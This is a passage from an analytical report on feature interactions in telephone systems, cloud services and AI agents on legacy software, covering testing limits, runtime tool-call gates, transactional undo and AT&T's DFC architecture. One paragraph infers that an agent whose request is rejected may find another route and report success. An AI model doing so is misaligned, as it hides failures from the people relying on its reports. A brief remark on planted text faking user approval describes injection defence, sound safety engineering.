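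Some evidence comes from an early relative of today's agents, an expert system called Remote Agent that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. According to Kuhn and colleagues, tests of every pair of inputs found more than 80% of the errors that affected whether Remote Agent reached a correct plan, but only about half of the errors in its engine and interfaces.

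### Failures between separately built systems

The NIST method starts from a list of settings, and each team usually lists those of its own system. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied interactions between systems. They read 55 public incident reports on Google, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, and judged that 11 of the incidents (20%) were cross-system interaction failures. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. Cloud companies usually publish reports only on their most severe incidents, so the share among all failures could be quite different.

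In one of the 11, a monitor that Google had retired reported zero resource use by the company's user-identification system. A separate quota system treated the zero as the expected load and cut the resources available to that system. The resulting outage spread to YouTube and Gmail. It was reasonable for a retired monitor to report zero, and for the quota system to reduce the quota for a service that appeared to need nothing.

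Public reports rarely explain such failures in detail, so Tang and colleagues also collected 120 from the issue records of seven open-source data systems that companies often run together. One involved Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates computing capacity in units called containers:

1. Flink asks YARN for containers and checks every 500 milliseconds whether it has received them.
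2. For a small job, YARN allocates the containers within that time and Flink stops asking.
3. For a large job, YARN needs longer. Flink finds the containers still missing and asks for them again, along with more.
4. The repeated requests add up to thousands, which overloads YARN and delays the original request further.

Flink's developers assumed that an answer would always arrive before the next check, and a test with a small job would have confirmed this.

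About half the 120 failures (51%) concerned data that passed between systems, 32% concerned configuration and monitoring, and 17% concerned control functions such as scheduling. The data failures had several causes:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about how the other system handles data | 18 | Spark assumes that position numbers in a Kafka stream always rise by 1 |
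| Operation that one system does not support | 15 | Spark cannot use functions stored as files in HDFS |
| Confusion between types of data | 12 | Flink writes a time to Hive and cannot convert it back |
| Unspoken convention | 9 | Spark cannot read the column names in files written by Hive |
| Value without an agreed meaning | 7 | HDFS gives a compressed file a size of −1, which Spark rejects |

In 18 of the 30 configuration failures, one system silently ignored or overrode a setting that was supposed to control how it worked with the other.

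Each system already had plenty of tests. Unit tests check a single part of a program, and integration tests usually check that the parts of one system work together. Tang and colleagues examined all the integration tests for Spark, a widely used data-processing system, and found that only 6% involved another system. Those tests used one particular version of the other system, and a company might be running a different one. The researchers then built a tool to test Spark and Hive together, which exposed 15 new discrepancies. Developers had acknowledged nine by the time the paper appeared. Testing can therefore catch at least some cross-system failures if somebody takes responsibility for checking how the systems work together.

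Of the 120 failures, 74% ended in a crash or something similar. Tang and colleagues find this encouraging, because a test only has to trigger such a failure to reveal it. But people report crashes more readily than quietly wrong results, so crashes may be overrepresented in the sample. An agent could also make crashes less useful as a warning. When an old program rejects a request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task and then report success. A tester who checks only for crashes would see nothing wrong. This is an inference from how agents behave, not a finding of the study.

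### Overloads that outlast their trigger

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its trigger is gone. These can occur without any broken hardware, wrong configuration or software bug. The root cause is often a feature that normally makes the system more efficient or reliable.

Automatic retries are a good example. If a request gets no answer, the program that sent it tries again, which helps when the problem is brief. A talk by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), on *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, shows how retries can also keep a service down:

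1. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.
2. Some background work temporarily reduces its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, and the programs that sent them try again.
3. The retries double the load to 1,400.
4. The background work ends and capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and programs keep retrying.

Suppose a tester runs the same test on a quieter system, with 400 requests a second, and cuts capacity to 300. Retries double the load to 800. When capacity returns to 1,000, the service catches up and passes the test. If retries exactly double the load, the same software with the same retry rule recovers when the normal load is below 500 requests a second and stays down when it is above.

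Such failures have affected large and small organizations. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* reports that Huang and colleagues used public incident reports to study 22 of them at 11 organizations. They also attribute four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade to this pattern. These numbers cover only published outages, so they don't show how often such failures occur. Operators may fix many overloads before they become serious enough to report.

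Testing for every such failure is impractical because the outcome depends on load, capacity, the length of the disturbance and many settings such as timeouts. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues call such testing infeasible unless engineers first narrow down the possibilities. Qian, Tan and Zhang's *CSnake* (2026) presents a newer tool that searches for potentially self-sustaining failures by injecting faults and piecing together how they spread.

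Agents add another layer that retries failed requests. Suppose an agent tries a customer lookup up to three times. Its MCP server makes up to three attempts for each request from the agent, and the older connector behind it makes up to three for each request from the server. One failed lookup can then send 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3) to the customer database. Three attempts is a sensible limit for each layer, and a test of any one layer would show only three. This example meets the definition of a feature interaction if 27 requests would prolong an overload that three would not.

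A small test database can also hide a failure, such as the pensions office's clash between a login that expires after 30 minutes and an overnight run that takes 50. A covering array would include at least one test with both security fixes switched on. But if the test database held only a hundredth of the pensioners, the run would finish in about 30 seconds, before the login expired, and the test would pass.

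### What developers of agents test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars. They recorded what each agent could do, which safeguards the project contained and what its tests checked. Most tests covered basic functions, and few covered boundary cases, attacks or failures that develop over several tool calls.

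In 152 of the projects, an agent could do similar things by more than one route. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, lets an agent act through a command line, file tools, a browser and MCP. A rule that stops the file tool from deleting a folder may not stop a command that deletes the same folder. Of the 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorization and 106 had some way of isolating the agent, but they did not always apply these controls equally to every route. A test that checks the rule on one route would pass even if the agent could still delete the folder by another.

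Dai and colleagues counted what is in the repositories but did not measure how well the safeguards work. Coding and software-engineering agents make up nearly half the sample, and a hospital or bank may have private tests that the study could not include. The counts are therefore only indirect evidence about agents on legacy systems.

Even thorough tests of individual tool calls would leave a gap. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of agents and found that competence at single steps does not reliably add up to success on whole tasks. One reason is simple multiplication. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, a task with k steps succeeds with probability

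sᵏ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that success can fall faster than this, because an agent may miss an early mistake and build on it. It can also fall more slowly if the agent notices and corrects its errors. Better error recovery is one of the main reasons agents can now complete longer tasks.

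Requirements can also conflict. In TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under many constraints, GPT-4 often satisfied individual constraints but produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and a combination of models and external checking programs reached about 65%. These systems are all old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The pattern still resembles a feature interaction, but this comparison is an inference, and the agent may simply have lost track of a constraint it could have met.

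The review is more positive about short, clearly specified tasks, where it finds substantial and credible progress. These are also the easiest tasks to write tests for. A test set made up of them may therefore overstate how well an agent can close a month's accounts.

### What 300 successful runs prove

Because an agent may act differently each time, one successful test proves little. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of tasks, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

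(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures a week among 500 tasks at that rate |
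|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

The housing office could therefore run 300 tests without a failure and still mishandle five letters a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the affected tenants and how soon somebody notices the mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the real work, and repeating a few tasks many times does not provide one. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on simulated customer service for a shop, running each task five times. The best arrangement succeeded in 44% of runs and completed 27% of tasks in all five. If every task had the same 44% chance of success, fewer than 2% would succeed all five times, so some tasks must be much easier for the agent than others. If the housing office tests 30 letters ten times each, it learns a lot about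 those letters but much less about others. In the worst case, where the agent always treats a given letter the same way, the 300 runs provide only as much information as 30, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

Random testing can also miss failures that occur only under rare conditions. Suppose the agent always mishandles letters from tenants with two open cases, and one letter in 1,000 comes from such a tenant. A random sample of 300 letters has a 74% chance of including none of these letters. The NIST approach helps because testers can write letters with unusual combinations instead of waiting for them to turn up. Covering every pair of 50 settings took nine tests for predictable software. Running each test 300 times with an agent would take 2,700 runs.

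A computer can do 2,700 runs quickly, but somebody has to decide whether each result is right. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the most glaring problem with testing large numbers of combinations. Checking for crashes takes little effort but finds only obvious failures. Checks written into the program can find more, and in trials on smart cards they caught 80% to 90% of errors. Both methods would miss the error if an agent updated the wrong supplier's record with a valid account number.

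Testers have to start counting runs again after a model update, because runs of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. A small set of daily tests would probably reveal a large rise in the failure rate but would probably miss a small one. Thirty runs would have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure if an update raised the rate to 10%, but only a 26% chance if it raised the rate to 1%.

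### Order, leftovers and habits

A covering array of settings doesn't cover the order of events. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their approach may be less effective for real-time or other sequence-dependent software. NIST later produced sequence-covering arrays, which test events in different orders. Two tests can cover every pair of events in both orders, because the second can run the first test's list in reverse. For Harlow Paper, one test would change the bank account before the contact address, and the other would change the address first. The agent changed both in one edit, which neither test would include.

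In the second test, the warning would go to the new address, as the forger wanted. The test would still pass unless somebody had made the clerks' habit of sending the warning to the old address a written requirement.

Tests also tend to start from a clean copy of the data, so they can miss failures caused by what earlier work left behind. For example, an agent might put a hold on a tenant's account while it waits for a reply. If the tenant never replies, the hold remains after the conversation ends. Three weeks later, the program that issues refunds skips the tenant's account, as it does every account with a hold. Separate tests of the agent and the refund program would miss this, because the agent's test would end long before the refund program ran and the refund program's test would start with no forgotten holds.

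The table lists these and other failures that tests tend to miss. Tang and colleagues tried cross-system testing, and NIST has tools for testing sequences, but most of the checks in the table are suggestions based on the reasons listed beside them.

| What the failure depends on | Why tests miss it | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Testers usually run one action at a time, in the expected order | Run actions in different orders and at the same moment, with deliberate delays in the old system's replies |
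| Load | Test systems have less data, less traffic and often weaker machines | Simulate the busiest hour, remove some capacity, restore it and see whether the backlog clears |
| State left by earlier work | Each test starts from a clean copy | Run a month of work on a copy of real records without resetting it, including the overnight and month-end programs |
| Systems with different owners | Each owner tests its own part, often with another version of its neighbour | Name one person to test the exact versions and settings that will run together |
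| Unwritten human workarounds | The rule is in no specification, so breaking it counts as a pass | Have experienced staff go through the agent's finished cases and mark anything they would have done differently |
| Model updates | The successful runs involved an earlier model | Repeat the full set of runs for each announced version, and a smaller set every day in case of an unannounced one |

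## How can interactions be caught and resolved while systems run?

Tests on a clean copy of the data will miss a clash that depends on one night's timing, or on software another company installed last week. Telephone researchers therefore also worked on online detection, which looks for interactions while features are running, and on resolution, the rule or mechanism that decides what happens when two features conflict. Similar programs now check AI agents' tool calls, and some can cancel or reverse them. In experiments they have prevented many failures but also blocked correct actions, and few have been tried on anything like an old bank ledger.

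### Features from companies that share nothing

When one company built a telephone switch and most of its features, experienced designers could find the interactions by hand. Reiff-Marganiec explains that this ended with deregulation, when operators began to combine features from competing firms that kept their code and documents private. An operator might not encounter a rival's feature until it was already running. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* assumes a market in which firms "cannot or will not exchange information". An operator therefore could not analyse a competitor's feature in advance or redesign it.

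Most online designs put a feature manager between the features and the rest of the network. It intercepts every event, such as a dialled number, and decides which features to send it to and which of their responses to pass on. Early managers relied on tables. Homayoon and Sing's manager looked up each pair of features before letting the second one start, and Cain's passed an event only to features that the table listed as compatible. But filling in the tables required the advance analysis that competition had made impossible.

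Other researchers have features negotiate. In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's design, a small program represents each feature, and the programs exchange proposals and counterproposals until all can accept one. For the unlisted number, the programs might agree to display the caller's name. Buhr and colleagues had the programs write their proposals in a shared data area, and the telephone company Mitel used this technique in its MediaPath product. Amer and colleagues added a form of dynamic priority, in which each program scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 and adjusts the scores as the call proceeds. However, a feature can negotiate only if its developers built it to, so negotiation suits new systems better than old ones.

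### Trying out the possible answers

Marples and Magill found a way to detect interactions without tables, negotiation or any knowledge of how the features work. They wrapped each feature, and the old switching software itself, in a "cocoon" that can save its state and restore it later. Reiff-Marganiec describes how the manager uses these cocoons:

1. An event arrives. The manager tells each cocoon to save a copy of its feature, then sends the event to all of them.
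2. The manager collects the responses. If there are none, the call continues as usual. More than one response means that the features may conflict.
3. The manager sends the first response back to the copies, in case it triggers another feature, and continues until nothing responds. This produces one possible course for the call.
4. It restores the saved state and tries the next response first. Repeating this builds a tree of possible courses.
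5. A human operator chooses a branch, unless the manager has a stored choice from an earlier occurrence. Only then do the chosen messages reach the telephones.

This detects features that respond to the same event, such as call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and features that trigger one another. It does not detect a feature that does not run because another has blocked its trigger, as when call waiting suppresses the busy signal that automatic callback needs.

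No operator could choose a branch for every call, so Reiff-Marganiec automated the last step. The manager first removes branches whose messages contradict each other, which requires knowing what the messages mean but not how the features produce them. It then ranks the remaining branches by how many features they satisfy, then by priority, and takes the first if several are still tied.

In one example, someone dials a wrong code on a line with three features. Teen Line announces the error, split billing divides the charge between the two parties, and reverse charging bills the person called. One, two or three of these responses can occur in any order, giving 15 possible sequences. A rule against combining the two billing instructions leaves seven. Four of those satisfy two features, and priorities determine which of the four is used.

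Reiff-Marganiec tested 105 two-feature cases with all the features on one subscriber's line. Four pruning rules were enough to resolve every technical conflict, meaning one in which no state of the system could satisfy both features. When the result might only surprise a user, the method let both features proceed. Reiff-Marganiec judged the results without asking subscribers, so the test shows that the rules worked as intended but not whether subscribers would have agreed with them.

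Speed was a greater concern. With six features responding to one event, the manager built its tree in about half a second. With seven responding to a dialled number, the tree had 44,066 nodes and took 32 seconds. Applying the pruning rules during construction reduced this to 19 seconds. A slow lookup took all but 1.4 seconds of that, and Reiff-Marganiec expected a better data structure to fix it. The computer had a 450-megahertz processor, so a modern one would be much faster, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of features and the length of their responses.

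The trials used a model of a telephone system, partly because the available test network was fragile. They also showed that detection would be limited even with faster hardware, because each exchange in a public network controls only its own end of a call. If A forwards to B and B forwards to A, each exchange commits to its own forwarding before the call comes back, so neither detects the loop. The screened call would probably go undetected too if the caller and the forwarding subscriber were on different exchanges.

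Reiff-Marganiec assumes that features have no side effects apart from changes to a few known variables, such as whether a line is busy. We infer that this assumption would create another difficulty if the method were applied to agents. For example, a manager could safely try out an edit to Harlow Paper's record only if the trial did not also send the supplier a real warning.

### Conditions that outlast a feature's turn

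Originating call screening failed because it checked the dialled number and then shut down. In *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, Hay and Atlee (2000) let a feature declare an invariant, a condition that should hold until the feature withdraws it. For screening, the invariant is that the caller must not be connected to anyone on the screening list, however the call is routed.

They describe each feature as a set of transitions, each with a condition and the changes to make when it holds. Their composition operator, the rule for running features together, collects all the transitions that are ready to run and checks them in order of priority. It selects a transition only if its changes do not conflict with those of transitions already selected and do not violate a higher-priority feature's invariant.

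For example, when a caller who pays to hide their number lifts the receiver, the blocking feature sets an invariant that the number must not be revealed. If the other person's caller display would then show the number, the operator blocks that transition but lets the telephone ring. The invariants are "weak" because a higher-priority feature can override them. An emergency call could override a screening rule, but the rule would still apply to every lower-priority feature.

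Hay and Atlee tried this on the Bellcore benchmark and easily ranked its features so that the results seemed reasonable, but they had not yet compared those results with what users expected. A fixed ranking would also be hard to apply to Zave's example of Alice and Bob, where identical forwarding settings need different treatment depending on why Alice chose them.

### Checking each tool call

For agents, the nearest equivalent of a feature manager is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Doshi and colleagues only planned such a program, but others have built and tested them. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For instance, when a simulated household robot is about to pour a liquid, the program checks whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it isn't.

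With handwritten rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without them, it had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took one to three milliseconds, while a task took about ten seconds or more. Rules written by a language model were less reliable. One, based on a vague instruction about unsafe pouring, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

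Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a case closer to institutional software: a simulated airline whose booking tools accept any correctly formatted request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. They added four "gates", short programs that compare a proposed change with the booking record and a policy rule. If a gate rejects the change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

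The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. These models are old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current agents. The more important result is that in 78% of the small model's failures, the final record was wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator would have had no reason to check it.

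The gates differed greatly in quality. All 161 blocks by a gate that checked whether a booking could be cancelled were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks stopped changes that the correct solution required. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the small model, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five times. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks where gates intervened. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, similar gates gave no measurable benefit, and a mistake in one of them blocked corrected requests that the shop would have accepted.

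A gate also needs reliable facts. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If planted text leads an agent to claim that "the user has approved this transfer", the claim doesn't count as approval. Each real approval works only once, so a second attempt needs a new one.

### Holding back and undoing

A gate can stop only calls that break a written rule. Transactional execution deals with tasks that fail partway through by grouping several tool calls so that either all of them take effect or the system cancels the group. Databases have long done this for their own records, but they cannot undo an email that has been sent. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, in which each step has a compensating action that can later reverse its business effect, as a refund does for a charge.

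Several systems adapt this idea. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so it can later work out how to reverse that step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every call and runs the compensations in reverse order after a failure. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects until it has validated the whole task. *POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM and similar systems because people can examine the recovery steps only after those steps have run.

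*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holding back with compensation. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

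To test this, the researchers set up 500 cases in which an email should not go out, for reasons such as a failed tool or outdated information.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods sent no wrong emails either, but needed more code for each tool.

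In another test, agents handled shop orders while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, far higher than in a normal system. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restarting from a checkpoint effectively tied with it, completing 16 (53%), while the other six methods completed between 0% and 7%. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints therefore lies mainly in handling actions that can't be undone.

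### An agent and a nightly job on one account

Suppose a customer's account holds £500. An overnight batch job, a program that works through all the accounts in turn, deducts a £20 fee. On the same night, an agent has to add a £100 refund, using a tool that sets the balance to a given figure. The balance should end at £580. In this invented example, the following happens instead:

1. The agent reads £500 and calculates a new balance of £600.
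2. While the model is still running, the batch job reads £500 and writes £480.
3. The agent writes £600.

The fee has vanished, and neither program reports an error. Either would have worked alone.

When a manager resolves a clash by priority, it keeps one update and refuses the other instead of combining them. If the batch job has priority, the manager refuses the agent's write, so the balance is £480 and the customer is still owed £100. The agent can correct this by reading the balance again and writing £580, but if it repeats its first request, it recreates the error.

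Locking can combine the two updates. The agent locks the record before reading it and releases it after writing £600. The batch job waits, reads £600 and writes £580. Locking each call separately would not help, because the job could still write between the agent's read and its write. When Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents change the same orders, locks on single calls allowed almost five conflicts per run, while locks on the whole task allowed none but added an average wait of 112 milliseconds. The wait grew when they included a real model call, which took about 700 milliseconds. An agent that stopped to ask a manager for approval might hold the lock and delay the batch job until morning.

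Checking a version number avoids the wait. The ledger accepts the agent's write only if the record's version number has not changed since the agent read it. In this case, the number has changed, so the agent must read the new value, £480, and try again. In the same experiment, this method also prevented every conflict, but with a real model it rejected three writes per run.

Compensation corrects an error after it has happened. Once somebody notices the wrong balance of £600, a correcting entry deducts the missing £20 fee. The entry has to correct the business effect of the error, and restoring an old value doesn't always do that. Suppose the balance had correctly reached £580 and staff then discovered that the refund was a mistake. Restoring the £500 that the agent first read would erase the fee, whereas deducting the £100 refund would give the correct balance of £480. Neither correction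 would recall a statement already sent to the customer.

### Where these methods stop working

An old ledger may offer no lock, no version number and no way to reverse an entry. Reiff-Marganiec accepts that copying a running process may be impossible in a legacy system, and suggests resetting the process and replaying its messages instead. That might be safe for a telephone call, but replaying messages to a payment system could pay people twice. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* assumes that a tool has no side effects if it has no known compensation, meaning an action that undoes what the tool did. This is reasonable for a search, but the opposite assumption is safer for old software, which may have side effects that nobody built a way to undo.

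Even good compensations can't prevent every problem. Other people can see a reservation before Atomix cancels it, and may act on what they see. If a task ends with two irreversible actions and the second fails, Mohammadi and colleagues concede that no program running above the tools can undo the first, and that it can only report what happened.

A monitor also covers only the traffic that passes through it. The batch job probably writes straight to the ledger's database, as it did before the agent was added. A lock inside the agent's MCP server would not stop it, so either the lock has to be in the database or the job has to go through the same monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends monitoring to how one agent's actions depend on another's, but this would still not cover an old program that reports to no monitor.

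Finally, the monitor is another feature, so it can defeat the agent's purpose, as the baggage gate did, and it can also fail. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to let a call through if the gate crashed, so that a faulty gate would not stop legitimate work. For changes to a supplier's bank details, an institution would probably prefer a crashed gate to block calls, even though this could hold up every genuine change until somebody repaired the gate.

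## Which design and operating practices have reduced interaction failures?

Engineers can prevent some conflicts by restricting how features connect to one another. They can also limit the damage through how they release changes, control load and revert to earlier versions. The most ambitious attempt at prevention, an AT&T architecture, ran a commercial telephone service, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from the people who built it. Software failures on American telephone networks affected far fewer customers after 1991, though it is unclear from the figures whether the industry's reforms were the reason. For AI agents, researchers have measured a few practices in simulations. Support for the others comes from reasoning and from incidents they might have prevented.

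### A chain of boxes

The software engineer Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave designed Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) in response to the feature interaction problem. *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's own history, dates the idea to December 1996, and their main paper followed in 1998. In DFC, each feature is a "box", a small program that runs independently. Internal calls link the boxes for a call into a chain between the two telephones. An internal call is a plain connection that carries signals and voice in both directions and has no features of its own.

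*Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, by Bond, Cheung and colleagues, summarises for AT&T the strict rules that boxes have to follow. A box has no information about what is at the other end of its internal calls. It can do its work without help from other boxes, and when it has no work to do, it passes everything along and the rest of the system cannot detect it. Programmers can therefore add or remove a box without rewriting the others.

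A router builds the chain one box at a time as the call is set up. It uses the addresses of the caller and the person called, the features each subscribes to, and a list of precedences. For Nancy's busy line, the precedences determine whether call waiting or call forwarding is closer to her telephone and so receives the busy signal first. This is the same choice as in Braithwaite and Atlee's stack, but DFC records it outside both features, where an engineer can change it.

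Zave, in *From Architecture to Requirements*, gives a simplified version of the routing rules. Applied to the screened call, in which A has blocked C and B forwards calls to C, they work like this:

1. A dials B. A's telephone sends a setup signal with the source address A and the target address B.
2. The router looks for features that A uses on outgoing calls, finds screening, and sends the call to A's screening box.
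3. The screening box looks for B on its list, does not find it, and continues the call.
4. A has no more outgoing features, so the router looks for features that B uses on incoming calls, and finds forwarding.
5. The forwarding box changes the target address to C and continues the call. The router looks for C's incoming features, finds none, and rings C's telephone.

These rules alone do not protect A. The screening box is still in the chain and could end the call if it received the new target's address. But Zave adds a privacy property that hides this address from everything on A's side of the forwarding box, so that people can take calls at a public address without revealing a private one. DFC therefore makes the outcome predictable, but A's screening does not stop the forwarded call.

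The same rules do protect people who want to block incoming calls. In an example from Zave's list of bad interactions, Carol blocks calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's address with Bob's. The call now appears to come from Bob, so Carol's blocking feature lets it through. Zave's first rule for changing addresses prevents this by forbidding features that handle incoming calls from changing the source address. The call then reaches Carol's blocking feature with Alice's address still attached, and the feature stops it.

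Another rule prevents forwarding loops by requiring every change of target to lead to a more concrete address, for example from a sales group to one of its members, or from a person to the telephone on that person's desk. A loop would have to return to a more abstract address, which the rule forbids. The rule also prevents plain forwarding from one person to another, so a subscriber would need a separate address for a role, such as duty manager, which the system could translate into the person on duty. According to Zave's *Ideal Address Translation*, such rules are appealing because features can follow them without explicitly cooperating.

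All this assumes that someone can put hundreds of features in a sensible order. Zimmer and Atlee (2005), in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features*, tested whether that was feasible by sorting more than 300 features into 12 categories by purpose. Ordering categories instead of individual features reduces the number of pairs to consider from 44,850, for 300 features, to 66. Blocking features, for example, come after features that turn a nickname into a number, so that a caller cannot reach a blocked number by using its nickname.

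Billing features were the one category that did not fit the order. A billing feature needs to know where the call is going next, so it has to come after any feature that redirects the call. But once a call has been redirected, the router stops adding features from the old address, so it would skip the billing feature. Zimmer and Atlee concluded that the architecture needed a special rule for billing features. They were still working on proofs that the order met their principles, and did not claim that the categories would suit other kinds of software.

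### AT&T's experience

AT&T used DFC to build the advanced features of CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service. Within two months of starting, the team delivered 11 features for the first customer trial, including complicated ones such as ten-way calling and moving a call to another telephone mid-conversation. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. Bond and colleagues reported very few bugs in the feature code and found it easy to add features in later releases.

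CallVantage went on to serve 100,000 customers, according to *Distributed Feature Composition*. The same team built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day. A Java standard for internet telephone software also adopted some of DFC's ideas. DFC was therefore used in production, unlike many of the methods that Calder and colleagues reviewed.

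It is harder to judge how much of this success came from the architecture. Bond and colleagues believed their speed was unprecedented, but no other team built the same features another way for comparison. They also reused features from earlier services, and AT&T had been developing its internet version of DFC since 1999, so the two-month figure excludes several years of preparation. By contrast, Zave put the productivity of programmers on a large telephone switch at "1 line of code per meeting", though this seems to be a complaint rather than a measurement.

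The team analysed interactions while designing and writing the features, but Bond and colleagues do not report how many it found or how many reached customers. Feature code with few bugs can still have many interactions, because two correct boxes can conflict. Some conflicts remained difficult long after DFC was in use. *About Feature Interaction* describes a 2011 paper by Zave on features that act mid-call or involve several people or devices, and calls their interactions the "most difficult and most mysterious" kind.

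The DFC team struggled throughout the project to make its software fast enough, although by 2005 it considered the slowdown from modularity almost negligible. AT&T regarded DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology", in the team's words, because it put modularity ahead of performance and industry standards.

Most of CallVantage's maintenance problems arose where it connected to other companies' equipment, and these problems were frequent. The team handled them by writing extra software boxes that compensated for the deficiencies of a particular device. Because each workaround was confined to its own box, the team could remove it when the device improved. An institution could isolate the quirks of an old ledger in the same way, though this is an inference from telephone equipment.

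The same sources are less encouraging about replacing the old system's own structure. Zave reported that most of the progress on these problems came after giving up on accommodating every legacy system. Where the rules don't hold across the whole network, Zave suggests enforcing them only within a smaller part of it. A bank, for example, might enforce them only on the new connections between its agents and its ledger, and leave its overnight programs as they are.

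### Bredereke's objection

A company that organizes software by features can sell a new feature without rewriting the old ones. Bredereke (2004) argues in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements* that this approach hides the interactions between features. Each feature has its own description, but no description covers what happens when two features are combined. That depends on the rule for combining them, which Zave represents with the plus sign in B + F1 + F2.

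Features also remove existing behaviour. Call forwarding, for example, sends calls to a new number and stops them reaching the number dialled. Engineers therefore cannot assume that what is true of the base system will stay true after they add a feature. *Feature Modularity* (Atlee, 2015) quotes Zave as unable to think of a single interesting statement that would hold for a system with every feature of the public telephone network.

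Zave's talk on architecture, from the same period, comes closest to a reply to Bredereke. Zave concedes that describing software by its features makes interactions implicit and hard to understand, but considers this unavoidable if features are to be easy to add. On this view, the remedy is to constrain how features combine, as DFC does. Bredereke mainly criticized a looser design, the intelligent network, in which a feature could interrupt basic call handling at one point and resume it at almost any other. Bredereke approved of DFC's simple boxes and of its ability to work with the existing telephone network, though calls involving that network lost some functions.

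Atlee partly supports both. Putting features in a chain prevents two of them from reacting to the same event at once, but an engineer has to infer from their order which one takes priority. Atlee's alternative runs the features in parallel and sends their requests to a "resolution module", one for each thing they control. In a car on a slippery road, for example, cruise control may request more engine power while traction control requests less to stop the wheels from slipping. The module for engine power would apply a written rule, such as choosing the lower figure.

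Atlee does not think engineers can work out the ideal answer for every combination of features, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Atlee recommends doing this for closely related features, such as several versions of cruise control, and relying on default rules for the rest. Some defaults will produce results that nobody would have chosen.

Bredereke would instead group requirements that are likely to change together. In a trial specification with nine features, Bredereke separated three ideas that a telephone number had combined: the device, the person using it and that person's role. Screening then became two features, one that blocks a device and one that blocks a user. Forwarding also became two, one for a person who has moved to another telephone and one for a person who has handed a role to someone else. After these changes, every combination of screening and forwarding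 worked.

However, the two screening features contradicted each other. A checking tool caught the conflict, and Bredereke had to specify what should happen when a subscriber had both. This shows that clearer concepts can bring new conflicts. The trial was also a specification of about 40 pages, not a working exchange. Bredereke acknowledges that the method needs rigorous, written requirements, which can be hard to obtain for a legacy system.

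In the panel discussion *Panel on Features*, Bredereke judged features unsuitable for critical components because a new feature can easily violate an unwritten assumption. Bredereke's answer was "Quite some" when the question was how many lives feature interactions had cost, and "None?" when it was how many lives detection and resolution had saved.

### What changed after the 1991 outages

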